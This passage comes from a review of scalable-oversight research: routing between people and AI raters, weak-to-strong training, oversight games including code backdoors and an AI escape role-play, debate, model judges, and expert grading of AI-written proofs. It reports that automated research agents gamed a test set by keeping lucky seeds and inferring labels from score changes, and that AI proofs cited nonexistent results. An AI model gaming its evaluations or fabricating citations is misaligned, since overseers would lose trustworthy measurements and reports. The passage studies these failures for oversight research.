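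They also tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change, and people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time. Majority-vote accuracy improved less than individual accuracy, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

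In the other, the AI split each question into parts, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the AI combined the answers. This seemed to help with factual questions that require several separate searches, although the test contained only 20 questions from that source. The method failed on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The AI split the task into ten questions about subjects such as weeds and ground cover, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

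### Why the two experiments differ

The biggest difference between the two experiments is probably the task. In the DeepMind experiment, the people's majority vote was 7 points less accurate than the AI overall, but 11 points more accurate on the sentences sent to them. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people were 19 points less accurate than the AI overall and still slightly less accurate on the questions where the AI was least confident, many of which were hard for both people and the AI.

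People could use the web in both experiments, so access to search does not clearly distinguish them. But a search is more likely to settle whether a sentence about fertiliser is true than to solve a problem in organic chemistry. On the set of factual questions designed for web search, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This is the same 1.6-point gain as at DeepMind, although here it represents only three questions.

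The AI's confidence was also less useful on some of the tasks. On the mixed set of low-confidence questions, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time with the best measures. On the three sets about suspicious behaviour, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

An AI rater's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a developer choose which cases to send to people. This happens if, for example, the AI is right on 77% of cases and reports 77% confidence on every one, because the cases it gets wrong have the same score as the cases it gets right.

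### A larger test on safety tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks to leave more room for improvement. They collected answers from 416 people and two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI assistant was lying and whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction.

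The human majority vote was right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. The human vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so perfect routing between them would have reached 78.0%. On the test questions, perfect routing between people and either model would have reached 78–79%, compared with 75% between the two models. A rater that isn't especially accurate can therefore still be useful if its mistakes differ from the other rater's.

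Actual routing achieved little of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. A simpler rule, choosing whichever side agreed more among itself, did slightly better. With unaided people, it gained 0.9 points over the AI across all the test questions, less than a tenth of what perfect routing could have gained.

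Help from an AI made people less able to correct its mistakes. In one condition, people saw up to three suggested answers from Sonnet in random order, with its confidence hidden to discourage them from accepting the answer it rated highest. On questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly in its own test, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unaided people. On questions it had answered correctly, they were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided people. Splitting questions into parts with Gemini's help had a similar effect.

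These comparisons have two weaknesses. The researchers could not establish that participants were randomly assigned to the conditions. The assistants also could not search the web, while the AI raters did so on two of the datasets, so some of the assistants' suggestions were worse than the answers used for comparison. On the factual questions, the suggestions cut people's accuracy by 26 points.

### Mistakes the AI is sure about

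Routing by confidence cannot correct a mistake that the AI makes confidently, because no person sees the case. In the DeepMind results, the AI rater misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125 or so, more than half of its mistakes, were in sentences it was fairly sure about. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

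The problem was worse on some safety tasks. In the robot dataset, Shi and colleagues found 39 unsafe tasks on which people were right but all of Sonnet's sampled answers gave the same wrong verdict. Across the datasets on unsafe actions and deception, about 59% of the mistakes that people could have corrected were missed by all three routing methods they compared, versus 3–4% on the other datasets. In two of those methods, a language model read the question and then chose between people and the AI, so replacing the confidence score was not enough to fix the problem.

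None of these researchers trained a policy on the combined verdicts. Training could reinforce the AI rater's confident mistakes, so people would also need to check a random sample of the cases where it is confident. Shi and colleagues suggest testing forms of help on these confident mistakes, such as asking people for a judgement before they see any advice.

Another option is to combine human and AI answers instead of choosing between them. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than either alone on over 2,100 realistic cases, because their different mistakes tended to cancel out. With this approach, no one has to predict who will be right, but people have to judge every case, whereas the DeepMind system needed them for about one in seven.

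## Experiments with weaker models in the overseer's place

The researchers who combined human and AI raters did not train a policy on the verdicts. Training on human verdicts is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a small AI model as the overseer and a larger one as the policy. The small verifiers in prover-verifier games are one example. Researchers can set the gap in ability by choosing the two models. They also have gold labels, because people can already solve the tasks, and they can repeat an experiment in hours. But a weak model may not make the same mistakes as a person.

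### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models on labels from much smaller ones. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. For each task, they followed these steps:

1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels.
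2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on gold labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its score is the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, which the research group EleutherAI writes as

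(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 78%, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover none of the gap.

The measure needs careful interpretation. The student in this example is still wrong on 22% of cases, more than twice as often as the model trained on gold labels. Small changes also look large when the weak score and the ceiling are close. If they are 85% and 90%, a one-point gain counts as 20% of the gap.

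Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, but how much better depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers |
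| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% for some small gaps in ability | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the preferences |

The last row matters most for RLHF because reward models predict preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simplest form will probably work poorly for models more capable than people. They did not train a policy against these reward models, so their results do not include the further damage that selecting outputs for high reward can do.

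### Why the student can beat its supervisor

A large language model can already distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones before anyone trains it to sort them. The training labels only have to indicate which distinction the developer wants, and labels with many mistakes can do that.

Learning theory predicts that only random labelling errors average out. A weak model's errors are systematic, but they may be much like noise for a larger model. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. In a further test with different kinds of error, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

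Students still learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the student's first pass through the training data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on ChatGPT preferences and 15 more on language tasks. But finding the peak requires gold labels, which a developer would not have in practice.

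One remedy adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm when the two models were close in ability. The method also relies on the student's confident predictions being mostly right, since it would strengthen confident mistakes too.

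Later theory supports this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to training too long on its labels. For tasks with numerical answers, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A developer can measure disagreement without gold labels, but would need another reason to believe the assumptions hold. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) identifies two ways a student can improve on its labels, by correcting wrong ones and by extending what it has learned to kinds of examples the labels cover badly.

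### How human mistakes would differ

Burns and colleagues list two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human overseers.

First, human mistakes may be easy for a very capable model to imitate. Language models learn from text people wrote, so they become good at predicting what people will say. Such a model could learn to predict the rater's verdict, errors included, instead of giving its own best judgement. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models' mistakes.

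Second, the students had probably been trained on human discussions of similar tasks, which made their knowledge easier to elicit. Superhuman abilities would not appear in human text, and a few labels might not be enough to elicit them. A small experiment with images gave some reassurance. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a newer model that had learned from images without labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet.

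They also warn that people may make different kinds of mistakes than weaker models do, and suggest checking the results by having third-graders supervise today's strongest models.

### AI agents that improve the method

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adapting published methods to a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents developed a method that recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

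Another of their methods, which recovered 78%, combines each weak label with the student's prediction. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right about 70% of the time on such cases. Before any training on the task, the student gives B a 90% chance of being better. If the supervisor's and student's errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.26. The student therefore trains on a label that gives A a 21% chance of being better and B a 79% chance.

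This works only if the student's initial preferences are informative. When the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped.

The 97% is also hard to interpret because the agents could submit predictions for scoring on the test set as often as they liked. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Both are again forms of selection, with the scoring system as the overseer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

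The results on tasks the agents had not worked on are better evidence. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

The experiment also included tests on data that differed from the training data, a change known as distribution shift. The chat test included comparisons from other benchmarks, and the mathematics test used problems from a different competition. Some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data passed these tests too. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the supervisor. The new problems did not expose this shortcut because it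 worked on them as well.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods worked on new kinds of test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours and one attempt. The agents could measure their progress with existing tests for these problems. Where overseers cannot tell good outputs from bad, someone would first have to build such a test.

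### Training on easy cases

An overseer who cannot judge hard cases may still judge easy ones reliably. The overseer can then train a model on labels for the easy cases and rely on it to extend what it learns to the hard ones, which Burns and colleagues call easy-to-hard generalisation. This avoids label errors, but the training cases differ from the ones that matter. Liao and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for distillation.

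The coding task in the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues partly tested generalization from easier to harder problems. The training problems were easy to medium, and some of the test problems were rated medium-hard to very hard. The best method recovered half as much of the gap on coding as on mathematics, but the published score combines easy and hard problems, so difficulty may not be the reason.

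A developer who does not know which cases are easy can use the supervisor's confidence as a guide. One of the agents' methods trained the student first on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. It recovered 68% of the gap on chat preferences. The researchers had tried training on confident labels alone, and none of their own methods recovered more than 23%. The difference may come partly from the second stage and partly from the agents' repeated access to test scores.

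For training on easy cases to carry over to hard ones, the easy cases also have to contain the kinds of errors that occur in the hard ones. For example, a short program cannot have a bug that arises only when two distant parts of a large system interact, so even perfect labels on short programs would teach a model little about whether to look for such bugs. An overseer can also mistake a hard case for an easy one and confidently give it the wrong label.

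### How success changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models improve. They had many pairs of models play games in which one model was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. From the results, they gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with separate ratings for its two roles. The overseer's chance of winning is

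1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating in the game and H is its opponent's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance.

They then compared these ratings with a measure of general ability, taken from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They describe the relationship as a curve with three parts. The curve is flat below some minimum ability, where a model cannot play the game. Above that level, a model's rating in the game rises in a straight line with general ability until it plays as well as possible, and the curve becomes flat again.

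The slope of the line determines how much a gap in general ability matters. If the two sides start level and the opponent gains 400 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9% with a slope of 1, falls to 36% with a slope of 0.25, and stays at 50% with a slope of zero.

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Opponent's rating as ability rises |
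|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one secret killer among them | Rises more steeply | Rises |
| Debate | A judge must choose the right answer after three rounds | Rises | Stays about level |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot hidden behaviour in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | Rises | Stays about level |

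Backdoor Code shows the most worrying pattern, but its slope is steep because stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. In Wargames, stronger models used much the same escape strategies as weaker ones, which may be why they did not win more often. The models were also playing assigned roles. A model trained to defeat its overseer might improve in ways that these games do not reveal.

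### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap between overseer and policy is too large, a developer could divide it into smaller steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so each added step is another way for oversight to fail.

An invented example using the formulas from Engels and colleagues shows the trade-off. In it, the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, both slopes are 1, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability.

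| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four steps works best here, but it still fails two times in three. Without the overseer's 400-point advantage, a single step would work best, succeeding about 1% of the time. Chains therefore help only in games that already favour the overseer.

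Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to project how well the best possible chain would oversee a model 400 points above the first overseer. The projected success rates were 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate. The Debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge choosing at random would achieve. The projections are generally lower for larger gaps.

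These figures are better evidence about which features help oversight than about how often it would succeed. The researchers ran single steps, not whole chains, and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. If one corrupted overseer could sabotage the next step, the true success rate would be lower. Burns and colleagues' chess result is more direct evidence for small steps, because they trained each model on its predecessor's labels. But the same procedure brought only small gains on language tasks and none on ChatGPT preferences.

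### Weaker models as judges of debates

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges did better with two debaters than with a single consultant who argued for a side chosen at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when nothing was hidden. This matches the human experiments, in which the clearest gains also came from debaters supplying missing information.

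Engels and colleagues based their debate game on this set-up and tested a wider range of judges. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the judge's capability made little difference.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps when a weak judge's verdicts serve as rewards. Carro and colleagues (2026), however, found that the debates that had made people more accurate did not lead weaker AI models to correct their judgements in the same way. An experiment with only model judges would have underestimated how much those debates helped people.

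### Errors that models share

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the policy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a model has trouble judging answers to the problems it has trouble solving.

The researchers started with good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant an error in each answer in four different ways. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Other models then tried to improve the flawed answers, once without help and once with feedback explaining how to fix the error.

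The main comparison used pairs of revisions by a small model, Qwen3-8B. In each pair, the revision made with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not. A more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash, was asked which revision was better. It chose the correct one 87.7% of the time when Gemini itself could fix the same flawed answer without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it could not.

A stronger judge was not always much more accurate. Judges compared pairs of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3 Flash itself chose correctly 54.4% of the time, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 54.6% of the time. On the small model's revisions, where the gap in ability was wider, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly about 81% of the time and Qwen3-8B 68%.

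When two answers were identical apart from the planted error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the sound one at least 96% of the time. But revisions also differ in wording, length and organisation, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favoured changes in style over corrections of content. A judge can therefore miss an error it would catch in isolation if the flawed answer reads better.

The experiment does not prove that being unable to fix an error causes a model to misjudge it, because some questions may make errors hard both to fix and to judge. The gold labels came from a model, although it had a description of the correct fix and its labels agreed well with human checks on a sample. The researchers could not compare the judges with people, because their annotators found such long and varied answers too difficult to compare.

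Shared errors also limit what a developer gains from adding a second AI judge. If a policy and a judge each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, the judge shares one in five of the policy's mistakes. If they learned from similar text, the judge could share half of those mistakes with the same overall accuracy. Shi and colleagues found a similar difference on safety tasks, where perfect routing between people and a model would have been more accurate than perfect routing between two models.

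### Judging the work of research agents

Model judges face a harder task when an AI agent searches for sources, uses tools over many steps and writes a long report. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) collected records of such work and made copies, each with one planted failure, such as misreading a source or leaving out evidence. Two annotators confirmed that each copy had the intended failure and no other major one. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the copy.

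The 14 judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the flaws planted in reasoning, 54.5% of those in tool use and 47.5% of those in the final report, so even their scores often did not reflect the flaw. Success rates near 50% do not mean that the judges did no better than chance, because a judge that missed the flaw would often give both versions the same score, and a tie counted as a failure.

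Judges did considerably better on failures in reasoning when they scored individual steps instead of the whole record. GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. However, judges that saw the whole record were better at noticing when the work had drifted off the subject or when the agent had reflected on it only superficially. A developer may need both kinds of judgement, and scoring every step of a long record costs more.

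These results are much worse than the 96% or more in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, although both experiments used small planted errors. The judge in that experiment compared the two answers side by side, while the judge in this one scored the two records separately and couldn't see that only one passage had changed. Separate scoring is closer to ordinary oversight, in which nobody has a correct version to compare with the policy's work.

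Accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the original from among several flawed copies. Developers often use judges to choose the best of many outputs, and each extra candidate gives the judge another chance to overrate a flawed one.

### When training made outputs easier to judge

Training a policy does not always make its judge less reliable. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions in a few words and used another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to decide whether each answer was correct. Its verdicts agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 answers from before training and 95 of 100 from after.

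The judge accepted no wrong answers in either set. It rejected some correct ones, but this became less common. Yang and colleagues suggest that the trained models gave more definite answers, which are easier to compare with the right one.

The judge was given the right answer and only had to decide whether two short phrases meant the same thing, so the policy had little opportunity to persuade it. The sample was also small. With 100 answers at each stage, a rise of six points could be due to chance, and two of the six judges tested did not improve. There were no false positives among the 36 wrong answers after training, but the true rate could still be up to about 8%. Still, the result fits the control experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in which training on true correctness misled raters much less than training on a flawed reward.

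### When a model can stand in for a person

For simple checks, a large model is often a fair substitute for a human rater. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on 534 examples with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response could lead to harm or agreed with a reference answer. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with the human labels, which all came from one annotator. The researchers did not test whether the judges could withstand attempts to fool them.

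A weak model can also stand in for a person when the experiment is about training rather than human psychology. For instance, the experiment can test whether a student copies its overseer's consistent mistakes, or whether several small steps in capability work better than one large one. Burns and colleagues warn that the results may still depend on the kind of mistakes the overseer makes.

Models are poor substitutes for human overseers when the result depends on what persuades or confuses people. A small model does not get tired, run out of time or learn from experience between rounds. Jain and colleagues found that practice alone removed most of the benefit of showing raters quotations, an effect that an experiment with a fixed model could not have revealed. A model also cannot reproduce how a person comes to trust an assistant that is usually right.

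Researchers can check how well a weaker model stands in for a human overseer by having people judge a sample of the same cases. They need to compare which cases each gets wrong as well as overall accuracy, because a person and a model can each be right 80% of the time and fail on different cases. If they do, a policy trained against the model will learn to exploit the model's weaknesses, and researchers may learn little from its outputs about how often a person would have been fooled.

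## Records from data collection and from AI-made mathematics and research

Experiments on overseers need gold labels, so researchers mostly run them on tasks that someone has already solved. Developers and mathematicians have to judge new work by the strongest models, and some publish how they did it. Their records come from less controlled conditions than experiments do, but some cover outputs that only a few specialists could have produced, or that nobody had produced before.

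### Preference ratings for Llama 2

Meta trained its 2023 chatbot Llama 2-Chat on more than a million human comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. Raters picked the better of two responses and rated how much better it was, for example "significantly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". According to *Llama 2* (2023), the share of pairs that raters found similar rose sharply over the batches, while the share with a strong preference fell.

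The developers attribute this pattern to improved models supplying the later responses, so that raters increasingly had to choose between two equally good ones. But the same pattern would also have appeared if raters could no longer recognise the better response. Over the same period, Meta also brought in more raters and deliberately collected more conversations with several turns, which made the examples longer and more complex.

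A developer could test these explanations by mixing control pairs into each batch. If raters still see a clear difference in a pair from the first week, they have not become worse at judging that kind of response. Pairs of recent responses in which one has a planted error would show whether raters can still see a real difference in newer work.

Whatever the cause, close comparisons carry less information, so a developer needs many more of them.

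### Experts who disagree about professional work

Specialists with plenty of time also disagree. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by people and by AI models, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

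A grader's verdict counted as 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the person's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂ was

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

and it averaged 70.8%. Two graders who tossed coins and never called a tie would reach 50%.

Very different patterns of agreement could produce this average. If every comparison were equally hard and nobody called a tie, each expert would have to give the more common verdict about 82% of the time, and adding graders would settle most comparisons. But experts might agree 95% of the time on half the comparisons and 50% of the time on the rest, which averages 72.5%. In that case, adding graders would never settle the second half.

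Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from an expert's and less likely to be preferred. If agreement falls as models improve, the most likely reason may be that the model's work and the expert's are about equally good. They may also be good in different ways. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two graders could notice the same things and still disagree about which mattered more. Or some graders may miss a serious mistake. Agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because there is no gold label for which piece of work was better.

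An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another, but it agreed with them less often on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own responses. They recommend human experts as the main graders.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tested whether physicians could improve models' answers to medical questions, scoring the results against criteria that physicians had written. The physicians improved answers from September 2024 models but not those from April 2025 models. They may still have recognised mistakes in the newer answers, since the average score would also stay level if they corrected some answers and made others worse.

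### The first round of First Proof

Judging mathematical proofs is less a matter of taste, but only a few people may be able to check them. In February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) posted ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research, along with encrypted answers. Anyone could try an AI system on them for about a week. *First Proof* set no formal grading scheme, so developers first had to judge their own systems' proofs.

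OpenAI's chief scientist said that he and his colleagues thought six of their ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. By the time Scientific American reported this, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. The magazine described most of the submissions from all participants as "very convincing nonsense". OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* lists five proofs as having a high chance of being correct. The company had initially thought its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct as well, but changed its view after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

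Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that two versions of Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, each submitted solutions to the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. An AI reviewer had approved all 12 solutions, two of them after revisions. Human experts then rejected three of the 12 because one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate and one was based on a misinterpretation of the question.

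The critical flaw was in a proof for Problem 7. The proof used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without checking that the shape met the rule's conditions. The organisers' comments on the problem mention this fallacy.

Experts can agree about the mathematics and still give different verdicts, as they did on Problem 8. Three outside specialists judged one version's proof correct. A mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions and ended up with five votes in favour out of seven. None of the seven found an error, but they disagreed about whether some sketchy steps needed too much added detail for the proof to count as "publishable after minor revisions".

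The team asked for extra opinions when its experts were less confident. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but if a mistake fully convinced the first readers, the team would not have asked for another review.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. They chose ten new problems whose contributors had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Four systems produced 39 solutions, and a technical fault prevented a fortieth. The grading in June 2026 went as follows:

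1. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names.
2. At a two-day meeting at Harvard, two or three specialists refereed each solution.
3. Each referee rated the solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. An error was minor only if the referee felt sure that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction.
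4. The editors read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told the magazine that grading an AI-generated solution was a "painful, thankless task".

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
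| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Solutions in the first two verdict columns counted as passes, for a total of 17 out of 39. The systems solved seven of the ten problems, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out is a combined total and not the score of any one system. The best system passed on six of the nine problems it answered. Technical faults corrupted some Momus runs, so the result may understate what Momus could do.

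Thirty referees worked for two days, which is about one and a half days of expert time per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions in roughly six hours for less than $12 each. At that rate, a developer could easily produce more proofs than the world's specialists could referee.

### What the referees found

The AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. A rater who took detail as a sign of care would have been misled. Several of the rejected solutions also supported the crucial step with a false citation:

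- On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and the paper contains no such result. All three referees noticed.
- On Problem 5, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but misquoted a result that holds "almost everywhere" as one that holds everywhere. The organisers note that a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate.
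- On Problem 8, ProofCouncil presented a claim as known. One of its citations proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but after much discussion they agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

Correct proofs caused difficulties too. One referee accepted the Moonshot solution to Problem 6 but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were tangled and unmotivated. Kirchner and colleagues measured a similar loss of legibility on much easier mathematics. On a geometry problem, ProofCouncil copied parts of a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, almost line by line without citing it. The organisers decided that bad citations alone could not lower the grade of a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", so a passing grade did not mean that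 a journal would have accepted the work.

The referees also had an advantage they would not have on an open problem, because each problem already had a human solution that another expert had checked. Two of the Momus submissions were attempted proofs of statements that the contributors knew to be false. Referees of a new result would not know in advance which conclusion was right.

Researchers now use the referees' reports as gold labels for testing AI proof checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) left out the weakest system and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which resulted in a set of 16 proofs with 24 known errors. Requiring agreement makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the cases that experts found hardest to settle. An AI checker may therefore do better on this set than on the solutions left out.

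### Seven hundred open problems

Before First Proof, Google DeepMind tried Aletheia on problems whose answers the graders did not know. Over a week in December 2025, the agent attempted 700 problems marked "open" in Thomas Bloom's online database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The team published both the failures and the successes in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), as the mathematician Terence Tao had advised.

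| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Responses the AI verifier marked as potentially correct | 212 |
| Responses people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, complete or partial | 5 |

Of the 200 responses that people could grade, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, even though the AI verifier had accepted them. The team did not check the responses the verifier rejected, so its false positive rate and the number of correct solutions it rejected are unknown.

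Humans reviewed the candidates in two stages. First, graders who were mostly not specialists in the relevant area quickly narrowed the pool, accepting that their judgements might be noisier. Specialists then carefully examined the remaining 27.

The specialists spent most of their effort finding out whether someone had already solved each problem and whether the solution answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, rather than checking the mathematics. Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions were mathematically meaningless, often because a misreading had made the problem trivial. This final investigation reduced the count of new solutions from nine to five.

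Some of these mistakes would have been very hard to see in the proof itself. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as the database stated it, and the database had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. But Erdős had misstated the problem, which the team learned only after consulting outside experts. A solution to problem 397 was correct, but the problem was a variant of one from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089, apparently without its authors realising.

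*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how people had to decide what the question was after an AI had answered it. The problem's wording on the website was vague, and GPT-5.2 Pro's first argument settled only one reading. Participants in the site's forum agreed that another reading was intended and counted the argument as a partial result. The model then extended its argument to cover the intended reading. No one found an earlier solution, but Kevin Barreto, who had prompted the model, stressed that the argument closely followed earlier human work.

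### What a proof checker settles

A proof assistant such as Lean can take over the part of this work that consists of checking the reasoning:

1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its definitions in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
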